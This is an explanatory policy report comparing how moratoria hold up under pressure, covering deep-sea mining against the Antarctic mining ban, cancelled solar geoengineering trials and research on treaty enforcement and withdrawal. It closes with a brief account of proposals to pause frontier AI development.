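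Other companies followed. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, firms have sought or obtained American rights to an area about half the size of the area the Authority has designated for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Most of these applications came within eighteen months.

The Authority has struggled to respond. It opened an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were keeping to their contracts, and two of them challenged it before an international tribunal. In July 2026 the tribunal allowed the inquiry to continue but told the Authority to respect their right to due process. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that the council extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's contract by five years that same month. Talks on the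 mining rules resume in March 2027.

As of early December 2026, nobody is mining the deep seabed commercially. The Metals Company expects an American decision on its combined application by the middle of the month, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The decision may only certify that the application meets the legal requirements, because NOAA must complete an environmental impact statement before it can issue a licence. In November the US government also awarded its first seabed exploration leases, but those are in American waters, outside the Authority's jurisdiction. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) put the bid at $6 million for 31.5 million acres.

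### How far the comparison reaches

| | Antarctica | International seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ban on all mineral activity except research | No mining without the Authority's approval, and no finished rules for giving it |
| Does the treaty bind the United States? | Yes | No |
| Knowledge of the minerals | Rough estimates, no proven reserves | 25 years of exploration under contract |
| Applications to mine by late 2026 | None | None to the Authority, at least one to the United States |
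| Commercial mining so far | None | None |

The history of seabed mining rules gives some support to the view that the Antarctic ban has lasted because mining there is unprofitable. The seabed rules also looked secure while nobody expected to make money from nodules. Once companies did, one government invoked a deadline to force the International Seabed Authority to act, and four years later another offered companies a way to bypass the Authority.

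Yet the law has slowed companies down. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many holders of the Authority's exploration contracts have spent far less than they planned, and that they blame the lack of mining rules. If firms hesitate to invest where the rules are unfinished, an outright ban probably deters them more.

The comparison is weak evidence of whether governments would defend the Antarctic ban under the same pressure. The Authority exists to organise mining, and its members disagree mostly about when and how to start, whereas the Antarctic parties have agreed not to mine. Nodules are also easier to reach than Antarctic oil because they lie loose on the seabed under open water, so prices would probably have to rise much further before the oil became profitable.

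The United States could use its own law to authorize seabed mining because it had never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. But it has joined the Madrid Protocol, as have Russia and China, and none of them can use the withdrawal clause to leave before 2053. A company that wanted to mine in Antarctica under the law of a country outside the Protocol would need one of those roughly 150 countries to sponsor it. It would also need a port, ships that can work in ice, and buyers willing to defy the seven governments that claim territory there.

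## Why were geoengineering experiments cancelled without a binding ban?

No company has applied to mine Antarctica, but several research teams have tried to test solar geoengineering outdoors, with money and equipment ready. Although no treaty in force forbade these tests, three of the best known were cancelled between 2012 and 2024. A British research funder delayed the first, a Swedish launch site refused to host the second, and a city council in California stopped the third. The cancellations did not halt the field, and by the end of 2025 a British government agency and private investors were paying for more outdoor work.

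### Why critics oppose even tiny trials

The most prominent method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread reflective particles through the upper atmosphere. It imitates large volcanic eruptions such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, which temporarily cooled the planet. Marine cloud brightening would spray fine sea salt into low ocean clouds so that they reflect more sunlight, much as ship exhaust sometimes leaves bright trails in them. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) states that scientists understand the likely effect on global temperature reasonably well. They know much less about how either method would affect regional rainfall, farming and ecosystems.

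Large-scale use would also be hard to stop. Most reflective particles soon fall out of the air, so somebody would have to keep spraying. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* explains that temperatures could rise dangerously fast if the spraying suddenly ended, which researchers call "termination shock".

A small trial carries none of these dangers. Talati's example is an experiment that releases about a kilogram of particles, far less than a plane emits in one flight. Opponents object mainly to what a trial could lead to. In Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024), Silvia Ribeiro of the campaign organisation ETC Group said the ultimate goal of such experiments was to "legitimize solar geoengineering" and prepare for large-scale use, which would give polluters an excuse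 to keep polluting. The Indigenous Environmental Network objects to treating nature as an experiment at all. Some opponents add that small trials cannot show whether the technology is safe, because its effects on the climate would appear only at full scale.

Researchers reply that small trials can measure what computer models simulate poorly, such as how particles spread and react, and could reveal that a method does not work. This is a good reason to hold a trial, but it doesn't address the fear that a successful one would weaken governments' will to cut emissions. Making a trial smaller or safer doesn't remove that fear either, which helps explain why campaigners fought a test that would have released only water.

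### The 2010 biodiversity decision

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a paragraph on geoengineering that campaigners have called a moratorium ever since, though its wording is much weaker. The text, which appears in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, "invites" governments to consider ensuring that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks have been properly considered.

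The paragraph exempts "small scale scientific research studies" in a controlled setting, provided that researchers need the data and first assess the environmental effects thoroughly. It doesn't define "small scale" or "controlled setting", so a government could argue either way about a balloon flight. (An AI pause that exempted small research models would need a clearer line.)

Jinnah and Dove (2025) point out in *Solar radiation management*, a history of the field's governance, that parties who wanted a binding rule would have written "shall". The United States, where much of the research takes place, has never joined the convention. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), reads the decision as covering privately funded research too, but notes that the smallest experiments normally fall outside it because they cannot affect biodiversity. A scientist releasing a few kilograms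 of chalk would therefore have little need for the exemption.

Governments have reaffirmed the decision several times but done little to implement it. In 2012 they reaffirmed it and asked one another to report how they had implemented it, but "very few Parties responded", according to a later decision reproduced in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*. In 2024 they reaffirmed it again by consensus and urged one another to implement it, according to ETC Group (2024). The next conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity ended in Yerevan in October 2026. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) does not name geoengineering among the main scientific topics on which governments took decisions there.

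### The London Protocol amendment

The other international rule is a 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a 1996 treaty against dumping waste in the ocean. The amendment deals with the sea and would be binding, but it isn't in force. The treaty's parties had become concerned about ocean fertilisation, in which someone adds iron or another nutrient to seawater to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. In 2008 they agreed by resolution to allow this only for legitimate scientific research. The amendment would turn that resolution into a legal duty, with permits and a set procedure for assessing the risks of each study.

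The amendment takes effect sixty days after two-thirds of the parties accept it (PortNews, 2013). The treaty then had 43 parties, so the amendment needed 29 acceptances. Twelve years later it had nine, from Australia, Britain and seven other European countries, according to *Marine geoengineering* by the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty. The Madrid Protocol took effect much sooner despite a higher ratification threshold, so governments have probably just seen little urgency in regulating an activity that hardly anyone carries out.

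In 2025 the parties noted a growing number of marine geoengineering projects, some of them commercial, and drew up a plan to win more ratifications, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. The amendment's list so far contains only ocean fertilisation, but the parties are working on rules for four more techniques and could add them. None of this would apply to balloon experiments in the stratosphere.

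### SPICE: water through a hose

In 2010, Britain's research councils funded the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project, led by Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned to test a way of getting particles into the sky. They would pump water, which would have no cooling effect, to a height of one kilometre through a hose held up by a helium balloon.

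The councils would fund the outdoor test only if the team passed a review called a stage gate. Jinnah and Dove list five criteria. Two covered safety, risk management and compliance with regulations. The other three required the researchers to explain the project clearly to the public, consider how people might later use the technology, and consult the public and other interested groups. A panel of academics and one representative of a campaign group advised the councils on whether the team had met the criteria, and the councils made the decision. Meanwhile, a loose coalition of organisations called Hands Off Mother Earth campaigned against the test.

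The team abandoned the trial in 2012. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the project, said in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* that the main funder had still not cleared them to proceed, and added, "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". Before SPICE was proposed, Hunt and two others, a Cambridge colleague and a consultant, had applied for a patent on the equipment it would use. Nobody accused them of wrongdoing, but other members of the team thought opponents could use the patent to claim that people were profiting from the research. Jinnah and Dove say the reasons for the cancellation are complex and still disputed.

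Because the funder controlled the money, it could stop the project without forbidding the test, simply by taking too long to decide. The stage gate also required more than the law did, since three of its five criteria had nothing to do with whether the test was safe or legal.

### SCoPEx: a few kilograms of chalk

Researchers at Harvard proposed a more ambitious trial in 2014, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon would carry a platform into the stratosphere to release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate (the main ingredient of chalk), and perhaps other materials such as sulphates, and measure how the particles behaved. The researchers hoped to use the results to improve computer models.

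According to Talati, the team was the first research group to openly describe its project as a geoengineering experiment. Harvard responded in 2019 by setting up an independent advisory committee, on which Talati sat. If the researchers had called the project atmospheric chemistry, they might have attracted much less attention, because the same equipment can serve either purpose. The Russian surveys in Antarctica are hard to classify for the same reason.

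The first flight was planned for June 2021 from Esrange, a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden. It would have tested the platform without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, led a campaign against it. Environmental groups appealed to Swedish officials and to the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs the launch site. On 31 March the company announced it would not conduct the flight. It said scientists were divided over geoengineering, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021).

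Harvard's committee had also advised against flying that summer. It wanted the team to consult people in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there, and expected this to delay the launch until 2022. Talati writes that the researchers themselves cancelled the test, citing Saami opposition and the committee's advice. Whoever decided first, the team could not have launched from Esrange after its owner refused.

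The researchers considered moving the experiment to the United States, but in August 2023 they told the committee that they had suspended work. Frank Keutsch, the lead scientist, abandoned the experiment on 18 March 2024. He said it was time to focus on other research, while Jinnah and Dove mention problems with public engagement and several technical issues. Vice provosts Shaw and Stock gave no reason of their own in Harvard's announcement, *An Update on SCoPEx*. Harvard kept its wider solar geoengineering research programme and expected to reuse the balloon platform for unrelated science.

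Harvard stopped in 2024 without being ordered to, and Sweden was not the only possible launch site. Opponents could reasonably claim some credit, since international Indigenous groups had petitioned Harvard to end the project and the team still had not flown a balloon three years after losing its launch site.

### What Harvard's committee concluded

The committee developed a process for reviewing an experiment's engineering and safety, scientific merit, finances, legal compliance, and public engagement. It spent much of its time on public engagement. It advised researchers to start consulting people as early as possible, include social scientists in the team, avoid assuming what a community will worry about, and plan how to respond to its concerns.

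The committee ended its work without recommending that SCoPEx go ahead. According to UC Santa Cruz, where former committee co-chair Sikina Jinnah teaches, she and some other members thought the plans for public engagement needed more work first. In its closing statement, which Lockley (2024) circulated as *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, the committee asked Harvard to consult local communities before any future flight and to set up oversight again if it returned to this kind of research.

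Harvard appointed the advisory committee after the scientists had already spent several years designing the experiment. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its existence, wrote in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that outsiders saw it as an afterthought or, at worst, as a way to justify the project. The committee and the scientists also struggled over which of them should run the public consultation, which never took place.

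The committee concluded that overseeing experiments one at a time is "extremely challenging", and that universities should do it only where no common system exists. Ten members argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) for shared rules that are in place before researchers plan experiments. In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, Talati (2024) regards the committee's framework as a model that others can improve, and disagrees with people on both sides of the debate who have treated SCoPEx as proof that oversight of small experiments cannot work. The framework may be such a model, but nobody fully applied it, so SCoPEx provides little evidence on whether it would have satisfied the Saami Council.

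### Alameda: sea salt from an aircraft carrier

SilverLining, an American non-profit, told Harvard's committee that small experiments needed less public involvement, and that public engagement "should not directly influence" decisions about any small-scale study (*Comment on proposed governance framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment*). It later helped to fund a cloud-brightening trial that roughly followed this approach.

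In April 2024 a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier at Alameda in San Francisco Bay. The team planned to release less than 100 tons a year to study the size and spread of the particles. It was testing the sprayer and did not intend to brighten clouds at this stage.

City staff had given permission, but the organisers did not announce the trial until it had begun. The New York Times reported that they had kept the details "tightly held" for fear that critics would try to stop them. SilverLining then presented the ship as a place for public education as well as research. By then, according to Talati, local officials and residents had realised they had not known the full scope of the work. Residents and groups including Friends of the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network complained to the city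 council, which paused the trial and then voted to end it.

Independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. Bedsworth thought the experiment was well designed but respected the council's decision and attributed it partly to the lack of open consultation.

| | SPICE | SCoPEx | Alameda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | Water, from a hose 1 km up | None on the 2021 test flight; later a few kilograms of calcium carbonate | Under 100 tons of sea salt a year |
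| Main opponents | Hands Off Mother Earth coalition | Saami Council, other Indigenous groups, environmental groups | Residents, environmental and Indigenous groups |
| Who could stop it | Research councils that held the money | Owner of the launch site; Harvard | City council |
| What ended it | Funder's delay and worries about a patent | Launch site's refusal in 2021; lead scientist's decision in 2024 | Council vote after complaints about secrecy |
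| Had the release begun? | No | No | Yes |

University scientists are easy to stop because they need a grant, a site and their employer's approval, and losing any of these can end a trial. Unlike Norway in the whaling commission, a university cannot exempt itself from a decision by its funder or landlord. Informal pressure is therefore effective, but it works one project at a time and only against people who need other people's consent.

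### Make Sunsets and Stardust

Two companies have gone ahead with much less outside scrutiny. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released weather balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in the Mexican state of Baja California without consulting the Mexican government. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit large-scale solar geoengineering, citing the lack of consultation among its reasons, and the company said it would stop operating there.

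Mexico's announcement ended the company's work in one country. It referred to large-scale practices, although the balloons that provoked it were tiny. At a UN meeting the next year, Mexico condemned experiments carried out without the consent of states or local communities. Jinnah and Dove take this to suggest that Mexico's opposition depends on whether experimenters ask permission.

Stardust Solutions has far more money. It is developing its own reflective particle, which it intends to patent and sell to governments. Talati reported that it had raised $60 million by late 2025 but had published no peer-reviewed research and had no independent oversight. It had begun to lobby the US government but had not disclosed details of its outdoor work. By September 2026 its funding had reached $75 million, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026).

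A company like Stardust can raise money from investors instead of relying on public grants, so it avoids the delay that ended SPICE. It still needs somewhere to work, and its plan depends on selling to governments, which could restrain it by refusing to buy.

### Britain pays for new experiments

In 2012 a British public funder was too hesitant to approve a geoengineering test that would have used water. In 2025 another public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), announced money for 22 geoengineering projects, including five small, controlled outdoor experiments. The British government launched ARIA in 2023 to support ambitious research.

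ARIA appointed an independent committee, which again includes Talati, to oversee the work, especially the outdoor trials. Prominent scientists have criticised ARIA for funding the trials at all, and members of the public have filed requests for ARIA's documents. The 2010 biodiversity decision is not binding and exempts small studies that researchers have properly assessed, and the London Protocol amendment, which Britain accepted in 2016, is not in force. Geoengineering Monitor therefore goes too far in accusing ARIA of breaking international moratoria.

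Other kinds of research never stopped. By early 2025 the Degrees Initiative, which funds work on solar geoengineering in poorer countries, had supported more than 170 researchers in 22 of those countries. More than 250 people attended a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The attendees were still deeply divided over money, governance and whether anyone should use the technology. A month earlier, *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) had listed 45 research activities meant to settle whether stratospheric injection could ever be responsible.

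Some of this interest comes from fear about climate change. The United Nations now accepts that the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. Many researchers who once hoped nobody would need geoengineering are now less sure, and fewer of them may accept the arguments against the early trials.

### State bans and failed international talks

In the United States, the strongest legal restriction was a Tennessee law passed in 2024, which forbids anyone to release substances into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". It began as one of more than a dozen bills against geoengineering that state legislators introduced that year. Many of the bills' supporters believed the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft are already spraying harmful chemicals for secret purposes. Most of the other bills stalled, but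 by the spring of 2025 legislators in 19 states had introduced similar ones.

These laws may not cover some experiments. SCoPEx would have released particles to study them, not to change the temperature, so a lawyer could argue that Tennessee's law does not cover a similar trial. Few universities would want to test that argument in court. The laws also apply only within each state, so researchers could move a trial to a state without one.

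Governments could not agree even to collect information about geoengineering. In 2019 Switzerland and ten other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members discuss environmental policy, for an assessment, but withdrew the proposal without a vote. Switzerland tried again in 2024 with Guinea, Senegal, Monaco, Georgia and Israel. The African Group objected that solar geoengineering posed "severe and maybe even existential risks" to Africa and would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

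Delegates then cut the 2024 proposal down to a report on how the UN might set up a public library of research and governments' views. That failed too, because they disagreed over which institution should be in charge and whether it should look at possible benefits as well as risks. Campaigners celebrated because they feared that even an assessment would make geoengineering look respectable. But the failure left governments without a shared source of information about private projects.

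Opponents would prefer an international non-use agreement, which a group of mostly European scholars proposed in an open letter in 2022. Under it, governments would:

- give no public money to develop the technology
- allow no outdoor experiments
- grant no patents
- never deploy it
- refuse to treat it as a policy option, including in UN climate assessments

More than 500 people have signed the letter. African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in 2023, and Brazil, Pakistan and Fiji were among the countries supporting the idea at the 2024 assembly, while the United States opposed it. Other scientists have published letters in favour of research, and critics argue that governments could not make informed rules about a technology they had forbidden anyone to assess. The proposal has no legal force, but it would prohibit both Britain's experiments and Stardust's planned patent.

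### Did the cancellations do more harm than good?

Some supporters of research believe that stopping careful scientists only leaves the work to reckless ones. When SCoPEx ended, Gernot Wagner, an economist who used to direct Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, said that a decision by responsible researchers not to do such work "gives ample room for irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas" (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*).

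The order of events fits this only loosely. Make Sunsets launched its balloons in 2022, after the Swedish cancellation but while Harvard was still pursuing SCoPEx. It was not trying to answer Harvard's scientific questions, so a successful Harvard flight would probably not have stopped it. Stardust's investors are betting that governments will one day want to cool the planet, so good results from Harvard might have made them more eager to invest.

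There is better evidence that the cancellations have made some careful researchers more secretive. Bedsworth reports that after the Swedish flight was cancelled, one of SCoPEx's leaders said that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". The Alameda team kept its plans quiet, though it may have had other reasons. Talati warns that if open research cannot succeed, companies or armed forces will do the work out of public view. But the city council ended the Alameda trial anyway, partly because of the secrecy.

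Opponents see the cancellations as proof that Indigenous peoples and campaign groups can influence the technology's future. They wanted to establish a norm against all outdoor experiments, but ARIA's funding shows that they have not. They may have helped to establish a weaker norm that publicly funded scientists should explain their plans and submit to outside review before they begin. Wagner, who is on the other side of the debate, also credits SCoPEx with setting "a standard of sorts for responsible research". ARIA seems to have accepted that norm. Stardust received a report in 2024 on how it should govern its work, but a year later Talati found no outside body overseeing the company.

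On this evidence, the cancellations probably slowed academic field research by several years and made public bodies more cautious, without doing much to encourage the start-ups. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends largely on how likely small experiments are to lead to large ones.

Neither start-up is likely to change the climate by itself. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Governments are more capable of doing so, and the methods that stopped the universities would work badly against them. Smith (2025) argued in *Field Experiments*, a set of slides for a talk, that larger trials would require a state sponsor and would be hard to deter. A government can supply its own money, aircraft and launch site, and the 2010 decision only invites it to hold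 back.

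## What do studies of many treaties say about exits, time limits and enforcement?

Japan, Norway and Iceland had easy ways out of the whaling moratorium and used them. No country has left the Antarctic mining ban, which is much harder to leave. Strict exit rules may explain the difference, but so may profit, because whales were worth hunting in 1986 and Antarctic minerals have never been worth mining. Three cases are too few to separate the two effects. Studies of hundreds of treaties can do a little better, although they have a similar problem because governments choose the rules they sign.

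### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review that they and colleagues published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and found 224. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

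Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Some may have done harm. For example, child labour rose among countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

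For treaties outside trade and finance, the reviewers compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The reviewers defined enforcement as the power of a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked equally well with or without enforcement, possibly because a country can raise its own tariffs against one that breaks the rules, even if the treaty doesn't provide for this.

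These results suggest that monitoring achieves little if nothing happens to the states it catches. Monitoring is still needed, since nobody can punish a violation without knowing about it. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a finding of no measurable effect may mean that researchers have not studied a treaty well enough.

The review also found larger effects when researchers measured them soon after governments signed. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because the negotiations themselves change behaviour. The effects may instead fade over time, which would be a problem for any halt that has to last for decades.

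### Hard problems attract strong penalties

Governments are more likely to insist on penalties when they expect cheating, which can make penalties look less effective than they are. Suppose fifty treaties deal with easy problems and have no penalties, and 45 of them succeed. Another fifty deal with hard problems and have penalties, and 35 of them succeed, but only 20 would have done so without the penalties. A simple comparison shows a success rate of 70% for treaties with penalties and 90% for those without, even though fifteen of the treaties with penalties succeeded because of them.

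The bias can also make enforcement look more effective than it is. Governments that already intend to comply have little to fear from penalties and may accept them most readily, in which case their treaties would succeed for other reasons. The review's estimate of how much enforcement helps could therefore be too low or too high.

*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* explains that environmental researchers call a problem "benign" when governments want the same thing and "malign" when their interests conflict. Antarctic mining has been fairly benign so far, while whaling was malign from the start. A fair test of exit rules would compare treaties on equally malign problems.

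Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a test of whether more demanding treaties carry stronger penalties. He and two colleagues read 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. The researchers also scored each agreement's depth, measured as the change in members' behaviour since it was signed. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

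This fits the theory that deep cooperation needs strong penalties, but other explanations fit too. The depth score measures what states did, not what the treaty required, so strong penalties may themselves have caused the change. Alternatively, governments eager to change may have chosen strict rules and strict penalties together.

Counting clauses also misses penalties that governments keep out of the text. The political scientist Koremenos (2014) argues that governments sometimes leave them out on purpose. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment provisions, while the coffee agreements of the 1960s set theirs out in great detail. Judged by its text, the whaling convention would count as weakly enforced, yet American sanctions imposed outside the treaty helped to stop three fleets.

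High compliance may only show that treaties require little, as Downs and colleagues argued. The SALT II arms agreement, for example, limited missile launchers but allowed each superpower to increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%, about as much as both had already planned. The scholars they were answering blame most violations on vague wording, weak administration or social change, and recommend helping states comply rather than punishing them.

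When governments did agree to demanding limits, in the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, several of them cheated in ways that vague wording can hardly explain. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

Trade offers a better test because the same group of states took on stricter rules over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the losing side in a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced that system in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments without this change. But in 2019 the United States left the organisation's appeals body unable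 to hear cases by blocking new appointments, so losing states could again stall rulings by appealing.

### When does cheating pay?

A penalty deters cheating if it costs the violator at least as much as the violation gained. It does not have to match the harm to anyone else. If the other parties might not notice the violation, the penalty has to be larger. In the simplest model, a party keeps the deal when

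g ≤ p × L

Here g is a state's gain from cheating, p is the chance that others detect it, and L is the state's loss if they do. The loss can include fines, trade restrictions, damaged trust and other states resuming the activity.

If the gain from cheating, g, is 10 and the loss if caught, L, is 40, the chance of detection must be at least 0.25 to deter a party. If the gain doubles to 20, the chance must be at least 0.5, and at 40 detection must be certain. Above 40, even perfect monitoring is not enough, and only a heavier loss will deter the party. The threat of loss must also be credible. American threats against whaling countries stopped working once the United States had little left to withhold.

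Downs points out that when evidence is uncertain, parties may punish a state that did nothing wrong and set off a spiral of retaliation. He suggests requiring stronger evidence before anyone acts, and raising the penalty to compensate. In the example, if a stricter standard of proof lowered the chance of detection from 0.25 to 0.1, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to 100.

A government with a right to leave a treaty can do so openly, so the quality of monitoring doesn't matter, and the treaty's own penalties no longer apply to its future conduct. If it gains the same amount, g, from leaving as from cheating, as the table assumes, it will stay only if g is also no more than what it would lose by leaving, such as benefits and goodwill.

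| Situation | Gain | Expected cost of cheating (p × L) | Cost of leaving | Best choice for the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate monitoring, costly exit | 10 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 15 | Comply |
| Same rules, but the prize doubles | 20 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 15 | Cheat |
| Prize doubles and monitoring improves | 20 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 15 | Leave |
| Moderate monitoring, cheap exit | 10 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 4 | Leave |
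| Weak monitoring, no exit | 10 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Cannot leave | Cheat |

Better monitoring can lead a state that would have cheated to withdraw instead, which at least warns the others. Barring withdrawal while monitoring is weak can push states that would have left into cheating. Real governments don't know these numbers and often disagree internally about them, so the model shows which way each change pushes a state but not what any particular state will do.

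### How often do states leave treaties?

Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. Governments ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or about 21 ratifications for every exit. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one member. The share was 14% for treaties from the late 1940s, perhaps because many had become outdated.

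These figures are a poor guide to how often states abandon a demanding moratorium. Many exits are routine, as when a government replaces an old labour convention with a revised one. The figures also omit threats to leave, which are sometimes enough to change a treaty.

Exits from international organisations have not become more common either, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), who reported 488 since 1914. In their brief for the United Nations University (2026), however, they also mention American plans to leave 66 bodies. They found that governments often leave after failing to reform an organisation from within, and that many later return. Iceland left the whaling commission after failing to reform it, and later rejoined. While it was outside, it joined other pro-whaling states in founding a rival body, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission.

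*Damaged Relations* (2023) finds that after a country quit a treaty, the treaty's other members became less willing to cooperate with it, sometimes on unrelated subjects. The study compares how often members and non-members ratified agreements with the country before and after it quit, which helps to separate the effect of quitting from anything else that made the country less popular with everyone.

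An organisation usually survives when a state leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* covers the years 1815 to 2014 and finds that a single departure generally does not raise an organisation's risk of ceasing to exist, but that the risk grows as a larger share of members leaves. The whaling commission's survival after Japan left fits this pattern. However, an organisation can survive but stop being useful if the state that leaves is the one whose conduct matters most.

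### Easy exit or hard exit?

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments are more willing to join a treaty, and may accept stricter rules, if they can leave should it turn out badly. The United States wanted such a clause before it would sign the Antarctic mining ban. But when leaving is easy, governments are tempted to do so whenever the rules become inconvenient, and the others may then hesitate to spend money complying with a treaty that could soon collapse.

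States sometimes leave a treaty even when it has no exit clause. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. All of them returned within a few years, and the organisations treated them as having been temporarily absent, which may have made it easier for them to return.

Arms control treaties often allow withdrawal but attach conditions to it. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles let either superpower withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but required it to tell the other what those events were.

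A notice period is another compromise, because it keeps the insurance of being able to leave while preventing a sudden exit. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that long notice should therefore attract more members. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied withdrawal provisions, including notice periods in 86 agreements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes four months' notice for an AI agreement and places that at the 28th percentile of Koremenos and Nau's figures. Roughly seven in ten of the agreements therefore require longer notice.

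The Paris climate agreement shows that delaying a country's exit can shorten its absence. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Huikuri (2023) notes that the country was out for just 107 days before President Biden rejoined. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired. Only the notice period, which applies for as long as the treaty lasts, delayed the second exit, and it took effect a year later with most of the presidential term still to run.

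Governments can also limit the duration of the whole treaty, or add an escape clause that lets a party suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving. The old trade agreement had such a clause, but a country using it had to compensate the others or accept equivalent retaliation. Koremenos (2016) used a random sample of 234 agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security to test when governments choose provisions like these. In her account, uncertainty about the future leads them to choose time limits and escape clauses, while a strong temptation to cheat leads them to choose monitoring and penalties.

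Her sample shows which provisions governments choose, but it is weaker evidence of whether those provisions work. An expiry date probably helps recruit wary states, since none has to commit for long. But on that date every party can stop complying without breaking a promise or giving notice, so leaving carries almost no penalty for any of them.

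## What would a pause on frontier AI be, and how does AI differ from the older cases?

No government has agreed to pause frontier AI, and people who want restraint propose different measures. Some would stop companies from making more capable models. Others would cap compute (the amount of computation used to train a model), limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI, or rely on companies to wait voluntarily. A full halt would be a pause, as would a compute cap low enough to stop new models from surpassing today's best. Speed limits and waiting periods would only slow development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known advocate of slowing down, but he opposes a pause.

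### From an open letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they refused, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. No company paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

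*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed tying the pause to test results instead. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify its rivals, who would pause related work too, until suitable precautions were in place. Companies would have to stop only when there was evidence of danger, but that evidence could come from a competitor's model.

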